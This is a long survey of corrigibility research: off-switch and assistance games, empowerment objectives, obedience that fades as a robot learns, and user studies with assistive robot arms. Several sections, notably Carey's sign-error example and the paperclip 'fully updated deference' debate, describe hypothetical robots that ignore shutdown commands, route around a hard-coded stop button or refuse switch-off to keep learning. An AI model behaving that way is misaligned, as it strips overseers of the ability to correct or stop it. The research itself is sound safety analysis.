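To measure how much performance they lost by using a point estimate and planning whole paths, the researchers simulated a cup-carrying task simple enough to solve the QMDP in full. The full solution had a regret of 0.55 and the fast method 0.62 (lower is better), so the loss was small in this task. In the main comparison, both did far better than an arm with impedance control alone. But the full QMDP solution also plans as if no corrections will come, so the comparison doesn't show how much the robot loses by assuming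 that its uncertainty is about to end.

### One best guess

A point estimate removes the incentive to defer in a more obvious way. In the example with the 60/40 belief, the action's most probable value is +10, and a robot that keeps only this value plans as if the value were certain. If the person errs 20% of the time, the robot expects 10 from acting and 8 from deferring, so it acts, whereas it would have deferred if it had kept its whole belief.

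The robot still prefers to act if it uses a more cautious guess, such as the average value of +2, because acting scores 2 and deferring scores 1.6. With any single positive estimate, deferring to a person who sometimes errs scores lower than acting. Deferring is useful because the action might be bad, and a single number cannot represent that chance.

The table shows how three planners would score the robot's options in this example.

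| Planner | Person's error rate | Act at once | Propose and wait | Disable the switch, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| QMDP | 0% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Point estimate of +10 | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exact | 20% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| QMDP | 20% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Point estimate of +10 | 20% | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Only the exact planner gives the robot a reason to keep its off switch. The QMDP planner still accounts for the risk of acting immediately, but the point-estimate planner does not.

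Losey and O'Malley, who helped develop the physical-correction method, had already described the problem in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018). They object that a robot with a point estimate "falsely assumes that it completely understands the human's preferences". In their example, a person pushes a robot carrying coffee away from a laptop, which also moves it away from a nearby table. A robot with a point estimate learns to avoid both, while one that tracks its uncertainty assigns high confidence to avoiding the laptop and low confidence to avoiding the table.

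The solution is a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements. The update has the same form as before, except that a matrix replaces the fixed step α. The matrix depends on how unsure the robot is about each weight, and the filter revises that uncertainty after every correction.

The robot can use this uncertainty in two ways. While someone is there to teach it, it can choose a starting position, or a virtual scene, in which the next correction will be most informative. Once the corrections stop, it can avoid whatever it is still unsure about, such as the table. Unlike the later real-time method, this approach takes into account what the robot could learn from future corrections. But it assumes that the corrections will come, so the robot never has to compare the person's judgement with its own or decide whether to let the person intervene.

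The fixed step can keep a robot easy to teach even though the robot has no representation of its own uncertainty. Since α never shrinks, a push of a given size moves the weights as far on the hundredth correction as on the first. A Kalman filter's updates get smaller as its uncertainty falls, and a filter that treated preferences as constant could become almost impossible to teach. Losey and O'Malley avoid this by modeling the person's preferences as drifting slightly between corrections, because people may not know exactly what they want.

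The joystick system learns from the user's interventions which goal on its list the user wants, and the physical-correction arm learns from them how to weigh its features. Both are also designed to yield, the joystick system by adding the user's command to its own and the arm by using a compliant controller. Neither calculates the value of keeping correction possible, but this does no harm because their planners have no action that would prevent correction.

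It would matter if the planner chose how stiff the robot is, and existing robots may be close to this. Losey and colleagues describe an earlier controller, from 2016, that adjusts its own stiffness and softens when the person pushes harder. If a designer let a point-estimate planner choose the stiffness purely to maximise expected reward, staying soft would add nothing to that reward as the planner calculates it. If the planner also modelled people as error-prone, stiffening would increase it.

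### Solving small games exactly

An exact solution keeps what these shortcuts drop, and the method of Malik and colleagues makes one feasible for small games. The older method treats the person and the robot as a single planner, which must choose a rule specifying the person's move for each objective they might have. In the kitchen game, each player has four possible moves. With two possible recipes, there are 4² = 16 such rules, which combine with the robot's four moves to give 64 options at every step. With six recipes, there are 16,384 options.

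Malik and colleagues noticed that most of these rules are pointless. Because the person knows the objective, the planner can calculate the person's best move once it has fixed how the robot will respond to each one. It then has to search only over the robot's four moves. In a version with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the six-recipe game in about 0.3 seconds.

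The new method also drops the assumption that people never make mistakes. It works with any model in which the person's choices depend on how good each move is, including one in which the person is noisily rational. The off-switch game needs a model of this kind. If someone added a stop button to the kitchen, this planner would score it correctly, as the exact planner does in the table, and would also correctly calculate when to ignore it.

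In the game as it stands, the exact solution mainly has the person teach the robot which meal they want. The robot begins by adding meat, which both recipes need. A person who wants soup then adds a tomato, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but it lets the robot infer that the person doesn't want soup, because they would otherwise have added a tomato. An ordinary inverse-reinforcement-learning robot, which assumes that people act as if alone, made the wrong meal in up to half of the games.

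How well this works depends more on the person than on the robot. In simulations with four recipes, the person and robot made the right meal more than 90% of the time on average if the simulated person taught the robot. If the person acted as if alone, the rate fell to about 70% for a rational person and 40% for one who made mistakes. With a person who acted as if alone and made mistakes, robots that expected to be taught did no better than robots that did not.

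Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people played the game on a screen with both kinds of robot. The robot that expected teaching did slightly better overall, though the difference could have been chance (p = 0.08). That robot was clearly better only in the hardest version, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. The researchers had told them in advance which robot was a "student" and which was an "observer", which could have influenced how they played and what they said afterwards. Some said they had played much the same way with both, choosing ingredients that would rule out wrong recipes. This suggests that people teach without much prompting, but the study was too small to establish that, and ten of the 12 had a technical background.

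Doubt can sometimes end after one step, in which case the QMDP approximation loses nothing. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) prove this for games in which every goal has some action that reveals it, provided that each player reasons about the other. They also show that without such reasoning a robot can do badly, even when the person is perfectly rational and the robot has the right goals on its list.

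In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two Tetris shapes. Two blocks already stand on top of each other, and each player will add one more. If the person wants an L, the next block can go on top or at the side. If the person wants the other shape, it must go at the side. Suppose the person places it at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if alone calculates that someone who wanted the L would have done this half the time, and someone who wanted the other shape would always have done it. If the robot's probability for the other shape was b, it becomes

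2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.3, it rises only to 0.46, and the robot completes the L. Placing the block on top also leads to an L. If the robot starts with a probability above two-thirds for the L, the person cannot stop it with any move.

This robot updates its belief correctly but still cannot be corrected in time. The remedy is for the robot to expect the person to teach it. It can then infer that a person who wanted the L would have put the block on top, which removes all doubt, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the resulting robot corrigible, in the sense that the person can steer it to any goal it considers possible, whatever it believed before. This is a strong form of learning from correction, and more useful than a willingness to learn slowly. But it doesn't keep correction possible, because after one step the robot is certain of the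 goal and would gain nothing by deferring further.

### Making the person's choices matter

Du and colleagues write the person's influence directly into the robot's reward, so that it counts even if the robot has no doubt:

R = R_original + c · E(s)

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, c is a weight the designer chooses, and E(s) is the person's empowerment in state s. In a simple grid, E(s) is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person can bring about within a given number of steps. In base 2, it is 0 if the person is boxed in and can bring about only one situation, and 3 if they can bring about eight.

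A simulation compared empowerment with goal inference in a grid where a person was surrounded by heavy blocks that only the robot could move. When the robot had two candidate goals and one was right, goal inference always succeeded, and the person reached the goal in 2.57 steps on average. Goal inference succeeded 55% of the time when the right goal was missing from the list, and 50% of the time when every cell was a candidate. Empowerment always succeeded but took 4.8 steps.

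Goal inference failed when the robot pushed a block onto the person's real goal. The person walked up to the block and waited beside it, because there was nothing better to do. Since the person no longer moved, the robot received no evidence that it was wrong, and the two remained stuck until time ran out. The robot had given no weight to whether the person could still correct it, and its mistake took that ability away, although no one had designed it to resist correction. A robot with the empowerment term would have moved the block.

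Counting reachable situations is too slow for continuous motion, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations from each state and rewarded a software copilot according to how widely the final positions varied. In their study, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the copilot's help, and successful landings rose from 17% to 33%. Participants tended to report that they had more control with this copilot and that it overrode fewer of their useful commands, but neither difference was statistically significant.

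*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* measures something closer to the person's actual influence, which is how much knowing the person's latest action improves predictions of the future. The software learns to predict the future with and without that action and rewards the robot for the difference, so the robot gets no reward when the action changes nothing.

In a simulated kitchen from the video game Overcooked, a robot trained this way waited for its partner to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one too, even though another pot was nearly full. It followed its partner's lead although doing so was less efficient. In the most cramped kitchen, it scored 91, against 39 for a robot that inferred rewards and 69 for one that moved at random. The partners were simulated, however, and the method has not been tested with real people. The paper also proves that more empowerment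 guarantees the person more reward on average, but only over long horizons and only if the person is equally likely to want anything and can eventually reach every state.

The shortcuts that eliminate the incentive to defer don't remove this reason, because the designer sets the weight on empowerment. In the running example, suppose the robot receives a bonus k for leaving the person able to decide. The QMDP robot with a faultless person then scores waiting at 6 + k and disabling the switch at 6, so it waits. The robot with a point estimate of +10 and a person who errs 20% of the time scores deferring at 8 + k and acting at 10, so it defers if k is more than 2. But a bonus large enough to restrain an overconfident robot will also make a robot defer when its confidence is justified, whereas the off-switch argument was supposed to make deference depend on who knew better.

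Empowering one person also does not protect everyone who might need to intervene. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds a bystander to a simulated grid and finds that assistants trained by goal inference or by empowerment both leave the bystander with less control than an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learns to leave the box in place. Goal inference does worse here because the user never has a goal in that corner. The empowerment assistant has some reason to open the corner, since the user might go there.

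*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tries to define an objective that covers several people and allows for their limited rationality. It argues that a machine with this objective would follow orders and accept correction without a separate rule requiring it to. If so, this would restore the off-switch argument's conclusion from a different premise. So far, the argument rests on analysis of stylised situations, not on robots working with people.

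### Assistance regret

In the newest theoretical work, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study the assistance game itself. In each round of their game, the person acts first and the assistant responds. They measure success by assistance regret, which is the difference between what the pair earned and what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the problem by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. The menu lists one response to each action the person might take, and the person picks the combination of action and response that best serves the current objective. Adding an item helps less when the menu already has good ones, and efficient algorithms exist for problems with this kind of diminishing return. Using them, the person and assistant can learn to get an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what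 the best policies would have achieved. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption about computational difficulty is false.

The person controls the choice from the menu, but acts before the assistant does and cannot stop or undo its response. A bad response lowers the reward, and the assistant learns from this for later rounds. It is learning from failure more than from correction, since the reward arrives whether or not the person objects. A designer could include an action that means "do nothing", but the assistant would have to learn to follow it, and would do so only because that increased the reward.

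The assistant also cannot take control from the person. The person has the same actions available in every round, and the sequence of objectives is fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect what the person will want or be able to do later. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so a disastrous round counts for no more than a wasted one. These assumptions make the guarantees possible, but they also mean that the assistant never has to preserve the person's ability to correct it later.

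## What proofs and simulations show about obedience

The off-switch game gives the robot a fixed amount of doubt and ends after one decision. A working robot makes many decisions, and each order or correction reduces its doubt. Whether it keeps obeying depends on what it learns from the person and whether that is true.

### Obedience fades as the robot learns

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) adds learning to the model. Three of its four authors had also written the off-switch paper. In each round of the game, the person orders the robot to take an action, and the robot either obeys or takes a different action. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and only the person knows the weights.

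They track two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward that the robot earns by using its own judgement:

advantage = E[ R(robot's action) − R(ordered action) ]

A robot that always obeys has zero advantage over the person's orders, so a robot can do better than those orders only by sometimes disobeying them. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot acts on the average of its belief about the weights. On average, this robot does at least as well as one that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes.

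If the person makes mistakes, the robot obeys less often as its estimate of the weights improves. In the long run, it follows an order only when that order is the best one. If someone gives the best order 80% of the time, a robot that has learned the weights follows those orders and overrides the other 20%. This is fine if the robot has learned the weights correctly, but the person can't tell from a refusal whether it has learned them very well or very badly.

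The simulations had ten actions and ten features. Milli and colleagues drew the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 at the start of each run. They drew new features for every action from the same distribution at each step. The simulated person was noisily rational, with a noise parameter of 2 (higher values mean less rational). The robot's advantage rose over time and its obedience fell, as the theorems predict. With a less rational person, the robot eventually gained more from its independence, but it took longer to reach that gain because it also learned less about the weights from that person's orders.

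Milli and colleagues tested a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the single set of weights that would make the person's orders so far most probable. This robot obeys the first order whenever some set of weights could make that order the best choice, subject to a technical limit on how large the weights may be. No other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights is more obedient on the first order. This seems to conflict with the off-switch result, in which using a point estimate removes the robot's reason to wait. The maximum likelihood robot also behaves the same way if its designer has misjudged how rational the person is, while the theoretically best robot does not.

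The two findings are compatible because they concern different situations. In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether hearing from the person is worth the wait. In this game, the order has already arrived, and the robot can do nothing to prevent the next one. The model therefore tests learning from correction, but not whether the robot would keep correction possible.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns a person's taste in risotto from comparisons, such as a preference for 6.5 units of butter over 3.5. After 30 such comparisons, its best estimate ranks the amounts as the person would. The robot can then try a new recipe at once, do nothing, or leave the decision to the person, who can switch it off. Benavoli and colleagues show that if the person sometimes chooses wrongly, the robot refrains from disabling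 its switch only if it is still uncertain about their taste. Learning more about that taste improves the robot's cooking, but it also reduces the uncertainty that gives the robot a reason to leave the switch alone.

### When features are missing

All this assumes that the robot knows which features matter to the person. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots that lacked some of the relevant features and robots that had extra, irrelevant ones. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been and could do worse than a robot that simply did as it was told. Robots with extra features were more obedient than necessary but eventually still reached the maximum advantage.

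Suppose, as an extreme case, that a robot can move at ten speeds and speed is the only feature it knows. Whatever weight it gives to speed, the best action is either the fastest or the slowest. If the person orders a medium speed, perhaps because the robot is carrying something fragile, no weight makes that speed the best choice, so the robot never follows the order. A robot that also considers fragility can explain the order, so it can obey. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

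They also propose a way for a robot to detect missing features. It obeys every order during a trial period, which lasts ten rounds in the simulation. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features would nearly always have obeyed. If this robot would often have disobeyed, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulation, robots with this check did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Andreea Bobu and colleagues later developed a related check for people's physical corrections of a robot arm.

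Carey found a case that the check misses, in which a bug makes the robot treat two different actions as one. Whenever the person orders the better of the two, the robot records an order for the combined action, which it would also have chosen, so it passes the check perfectly. From then on, it always performs the worse action. If the better action was to shut down, the robot will now ignore every command to shut down.

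### A sign error and a stop button

Carey's main example is a programming mistake. The hidden objective θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, the programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. The faulty robot then calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and it doesn't allow for the possibility of an error.

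If the person orders the safe action, the faulty robot takes the risky one anyway, because it looks better for both values of θ. θ is 1 in half of these cases, so 5% of all games end in a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the person would be better off without the robot, whatever orders they gave.

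A stop button on the risky path doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respond to it. Stopping is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. The off-switch argument holds only if the robot is unsure about the objective and thinks the action might be bad. This robot is unsure about the objective, but the action looks good under every possibility it considers. More orders can only shift its belief between two values of θ, and both lead to the wrong conclusion.

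A hard-coded stop, which works regardless of the robot's beliefs, makes the game worth playing again. The person orders the safe action and presses the stop button if the robot takes the risky one anyway. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

But a robot that knows about the hard-coded stop can plan around it. Carey adds a path that avoids the only state in which the button works. The faulty robot takes that path because it's the only way to be sure that nobody will stop it, and this brings back the loss of 50 in 5% of games.

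Changing the robot's rewards doesn't reliably solve the shutdown problem. If the designer gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly, so it achieves nothing useful. The designer could instead match the reward for shutting down to what the robot would have received by continuing past the button. The robot then accepts the stop if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if doing so brings even a slight benefit, such as reusable parts from the button. A robot that is exactly indifferent at every moment has no definite preference. If it settled every such tie by deferring to the person, it would have no autonomy left.

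Carey chose the numbers to make the point, so they show that such failures can happen, but not how often. They also don't refute the earlier theorems, which assume that the robot reasons from a correct model. The objection is that people want a stop button precisely for the cases where that assumption fails. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and can override the rest of the program. The robot should also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. The emergency stop on a robot arm already comes close to such a module.

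### After the robot has learned all it can

Another objection applies even to a robot without bugs. If the robot defers because the person knows something it doesn't, it could find out what the person knows and then stop deferring. Critics of assistance games call this the problem of fully updated deference. Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out the argument and includes an exchange about it between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the "Corrigibility" paper.

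In Alexander's example, a powerful machine thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when someone runs for the off switch, it concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. Guessing between the other two would give it a 50% chance of being right. Letting itself be switched off would leave people free to pursue what they want, which could easily be better than a guess. The off-switch argument compares only these two options. But the machine could also refuse to be switched off, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make those. By its own calculation, this is better than either guessing or shutting down.

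If people want neither paperclips nor staples, they will not be helped by the machine learning more. It will become sure of the best option on its list and see no further reason to heed their objections. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to protect itself even while it is still unsure.

Russell replies that refusing to shut down in order to keep observing is also an action, and that people might object to it, for instance because the machine is blocking a railway line. Unless the machine is certain that they would allow the action, the off-switch argument gives it a reason to let them decide. If the action is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about. Russell adds that the story works only because somebody gave the machine a list of objectives that excludes what people want. If the machine's final idea of people's objective were slightly wrong and people got 99.9%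 of what was possible, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine.

Yudkowsky answers that the machine will stop looking for evidence once gathering more is no longer worthwhile, even if it is still uncertain. He also expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that never needed correcting, but that machine would still not accept correction or let anyone fix a mistake in the rule itself.

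Alexander thinks the disagreement is about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people's objectives that nobody can correct. Milli and colleagues simulated both possibilities on a small scale. The robot grew more disobedient in both cases, which benefited the person when it had all the relevant features, as Russell would expect, but when features were missing the robot did harm. Missing features are common in robotics, because engineers often give an arm only a handful. The stakes are usually much lower than in Alexander's story, and a person can shut the robot off.

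Repeated decisions create a related difficulty, which Garber and colleagues mention as a subject for further work. In the earlier invented example, a decision was worth 6 points on average if the robot deferred to a faultless person. If nine more such decisions lie ahead when the person presses the switch, shutting down gives up 54 points on average. A robot that takes the press to mean only that the current action is bad would rather drop the action and stay on. The conflict disappears if the person can also reject an action without shutting the robot down, since a faultless person would then press the switch only if staying on was itself bad. Many robot arms already let a person do either, by pushing the arm to change its motion or pressing a button to stop it.

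### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

Garber and colleagues drop the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In their game, a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. It can tell whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, but only the user knows which system is running. The two facts are independent, and each version is equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

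| User's system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. A user with the old system should refuse, since running the code has an average payoff of −1, and one with the new system should agree. The pair then earns 1 point on average. That average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, because the user can then infer from a question that the code is new-style.

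One would expect the assistant to ask more often if the user knew more. A second example shows that the opposite can happen. There are now three versions of the system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code:

| User's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the pair does best when the assistant asks every time. The user agrees only with version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the user can see the full number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the average to 4/3. If the assistant still asked every time, the average would be only 7/6. Better information makes the user's answers about type B more useful, so it becomes worth asking only about type B.

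Garber and colleagues prove that giving the assistant less information, or letting it send the user a short message first, can make it defer less. As one would expect, always asking is among the best policies if the user knows everything the assistant knows or the assistant can tell the user everything, and the assistant never needs to ask if it knows everything the user knows.

These are constructed examples, and the researchers wonder how often anything similar occurs in practice. By definition, the assistant's behaviour gives the user the highest average payoff, so it is a problem only if that payoff leaves out something the user cares about. Still, the result undermines the hope that better displays and explanations will automatically make a robot more willing to wait for its user. Like the assistant with the code, a robot arm with a camera in its gripper often sees what its user can't.

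Some recent theory no longer relies on the robot's uncertainty to make it defer. Instead, the designer builds in deference, as with a robot arm's stop button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game and proposes a small set of additional rewards that guarantee corrigibility in it. Part of the definition is a check on whether an "off" command would still turn the assistant off. *The Oversight Game* (2025) concerns when to call on a human overseer with limited capacity, and doesn't model preferences as unknown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for agents that have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. Such agents would not need to be uncertain about their objective.

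### People who are still finding out what they want

In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, people are still learning what they like. The robot sees their requests but not how satisfied they are with the results.

If the robot carries out every request, the pair does exactly as well as the person would alone. The robot could instead choose whatever the person has requested most often, which filters out slips. Chan and colleagues prove that this works for people who know what they want and make occasional mistakes. It can fail permanently with someone who is still learning what they want. Suppose a person tries a new desk layout, happens to have a bad day and goes back to the old one. The robot now counts the old layout as the favourite and keeps restoring it. The person never gives the new layout a fair trial, so they keep requesting the old one, and each request reinforces the robot's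 mistake.

Chan and colleagues simulated people using five learning strategies to choose 50 times among four options, each of which paid either one point or nothing. One strategy was to choose the option that had done best so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. A robot that correctly modelled this strategy raised the person's total by 2.13 points over the 50 rounds, while a robot that assumed the person already knew the best option lowered it by 3.95. For three of the five strategies, a robot that made this assumption estimated the payoffs less accurately after five requests than before the first.

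The best choosers were not the easiest people to help. One strategy is to repeat a choice after a success and switch at random after a failure. A person using it alone never settles on the best option, but a robot that knows the strategy can tell from each request exactly how the previous choice turned out. With such a robot, people using this strategy lost 3.5 points compared with always making the best choice, close to the 3.2 points lost by the best strategy without help.

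A robot can therefore learn a lot from requests that it would be wrong to carry out. When people are still learning, it has good reason to observe their requests but much less reason to let them make the final decision. Chan and colleagues tested only simple simulated strategies, and nobody knows which, if any, resembles how someone arranges a desk.

### Steering a robot with one move

In the block-building example of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a literal robot, which interprets people as if they acted alone, may complete an L whatever the person does. The ceiling on what it can learn follows from Bayes' rule. If b is its initial probability for the other shape, and people who want an L place the next block at the side half the time, a block at the side raises b to

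b / (b + ½ · (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, this gives 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.33, so the robot still completes an L. The formula already assumes a perfectly rational person, so better judgement can't raise the result of this move above 0.33. Such a person has no reason to prefer either move when building an L, because both work equally well.

The solution is to give them a reason. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot imagine a person who expects to work with a literal robot that occasionally slips. If b is 0.2, this literal robot is certain of an L after a block on top, but only two-thirds sure after a block at the side, so it slips more often in the second case. With one point for each correct block, minus one for each wrong block and the amount of noise used in the paper's plots, the imagined person can expect:

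| Person wants | Block on top | Block at the side |
|---|---|---|
| An L | 1.76 | 1.32 |
| The other shape | −0.24 | 0.68 |

Now each goal has its own best move, which is why the ceiling disappears for a pragmatic robot working with a perfectly rational person.

This depends on how rational the robot assumes people to be. On the paper's scale, higher numbers mean more rational. If the robot assumes a rationality of 1, a block at the side raises the probability from 0.2 to only about 0.31, slightly below the literal robot's maximum. If it assumes 5, the probability rises to about 0.71. The less often the imagined literal robot slips, the smaller the difference between the two moves, and the more precisely the person has to act on that difference.

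The proof that one round of this reasoning is enough also assumes that the person loses no reward by signalling. It therefore does not cover the paperclip task from the original CIRL paper, where the person gave up 0.02 in reward to send the signal. It also does not cover games in which one move is the best signal for several goals.

"Corrigible" here means that the person can steer the task. No player in the game can shut the robot down. The analysis also leaves out moves that make no sense for either shape, such as putting a block far away, although a frustrated person might do that to make the robot stop. The method gives the robot no lasting reason to defer, because it works by ending the robot's uncertainty quickly.

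### The danger of reading too much into a move

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether a literal or a pragmatic robot is safer when the designer doesn't know whether people are trying to teach it. They proved a ranking that holds for any game in which both players share a reward. From best to worst, the pairs are a pragmatic robot with a person who teaches, a literal robot with a person who teaches, a literal robot with a literal person, and a pragmatic robot with a literal person.

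In the proof, the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for someone who teaches, and the literal robot is the best partner for someone who doesn't. The teaching is meant for a literal robot, so when the robot is literal, teaching can only improve the pair's result.

The block example fits this ranking. Suppose that 80% of people want an L, and that the robot knows this and makes no slips. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

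| | Person signals on purpose | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

The literal robot always builds an L. The pragmatic robot treats a block placed at the side as a request for the other shape, and it gives everyone the right shape if they use this code. But when people don't use it, half of those who want an L place their block at the side for no particular reason, and the robot builds them the other shape.

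Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on the choices of 60 people from an earlier online experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. The participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group only collected points. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would watch their route and that any points the learner earned would be added to their own. Members of this group often went out of their way to visit several safe colours, or walked over safe tiles repeatedly.

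As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the rewards at least as accurately as the pragmatic robot, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people taught in different ways, and some hardly at all. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were not teaching, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those who were trying to teach. In a simulation with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, since the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%.

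A more accurate model of the participants didn't help the pragmatic robot either. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting people's actions but worse at inferring what they want. So collecting more data and fitting people's behaviour more closely may not fix the problem.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, even if its model of them is wrong, and so gives them more control over the outcome. Their example supports this. The one person in five who wants the other shape cannot get it from the literal robot, but anyone who knows the code can get either shape from the pragmatic one. Milli and Dragan instead measured how well a robot identifies a person's goal from a finished demonstration. Their participants had no robot in front of them and could not notice a misunderstanding and try again.

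Both results can be true, and a designer has to choose between a robot that is right more often about people who aren't thinking of it and one that people can always redirect if they know how. The second seems more valuable for accepting correction, provided that people learn the code quickly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac used simulated players and did not test how quickly people learn it.

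## What experiments with people found

Real people push a robot too hard, change their minds or give up on correcting it, while simulated people correct it only as programmed. Researchers ran seven experiments in which a total of 150 people worked with machines that infer goals or respond to correction. Most of the experiments showed that the machine helped, but they show less clearly whether it accepted correction, and in which sense.

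### Faster, but less in control

Javdani and colleagues ran three of these experiments to test hindsight optimization, their method of helping with several possible goals at once. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup. They picked up each object once with the hindsight method and once with blending, an older approach in which the robot helps only when it is confident of a single goal. They were faster with the hindsight method (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

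Participants also noticed that they were faster with the hindsight method, but they felt more in control with blending (p = 0.007) and tended to prefer it. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the hindsight method), although with ten people this could have been chance. One participant, quoted in Javdani and colleagues' original 2015 report, disliked the feeling that the arm "has a mind of its own".

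The joystick recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked the hindsight method let the arm do most of the moving and nudged it only to change its choice of object. People who preferred blending often steered against the arm. One of them would sometimes have opposed the arm's motion even if the robot had been given the right object, so the disagreement was partly about the path to it. The robot could not learn the preferred path from the joystick, because it treated only the goal as uncertain.

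The second experiment used a harder task. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed results from 22. Each person tried to spear one of three bites of food with a fork held by a robot arm of a kind sold to people with disabilities. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so people had to switch between three modes to position the fork. They made five attempts with each of four methods: steering without help, blending, the hindsight method and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite.

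Lining up the fork took 18.5 seconds on average with the hindsight method. Blending gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, because the robot couldn't tell which bite people wanted until they had turned the fork to point downwards, which was the most tedious part. People succeeded more often with the hindsight method than with blending or without help, and eight of the 22 never had to switch modes. People again felt less in control with the hindsight method than with blending (p < 0.001), but this time they liked it better (p = 0.012).

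People therefore seem willing to give up some control if it spares them enough tedious work. Javdani and colleagues favour this explanation, though they note that the two tasks also differed in other ways.

The feeding experiment also included a minor case of a robot resisting correction. The camera's estimate of where a bite was could be slightly off, and people tried to adjust the fork by hand. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that their hindsight method kept moving the fork back to the wrong place. Some people managed to correct it anyway, which may be why the method had a slightly higher success rate than full autonomy, although the difference was not statistically significant.

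The robot's list of goals contained only the three positions that the camera had reported, so if all three were slightly off, steering could only shift its estimate of the goal from one wrong position to another. The robot still yielded to the person, as designed, but its own motion worked against the person's adjustment. The researchers suggest detecting when this happens and reducing the assistance, much as Jonnavittula and colleagues later did with their wheelchair-mounted arm.

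In the third experiment, people worked alongside a robot instead of steering it. A two-armed robot called HERB stamped four gift boxes while a person tied a ribbon around each. The researchers recruited 28 people and excluded two for not following the instructions. Each person worked with three versions of the robot. The first stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. The second predicted which box the person would choose next and, once it was 50% confident, committed to a different box and stopped watching. The third, the hindsight version, kept watching and changed its plan whenever the person did.

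HERB's hand never came within 8 centimetres of the person's hand with the hindsight version. With the version that committed itself, the hands were that close 0.44% of the time. The hindsight version left people idle for an average of 0.46 seconds, compared with 1.62 seconds for the fixed order. But it was the slowest overall, partly because the other two versions could use a more efficient motion planner. It took 65.9 seconds, compared with 60.6 for the version that committed itself and 58.6 for the fixed order.

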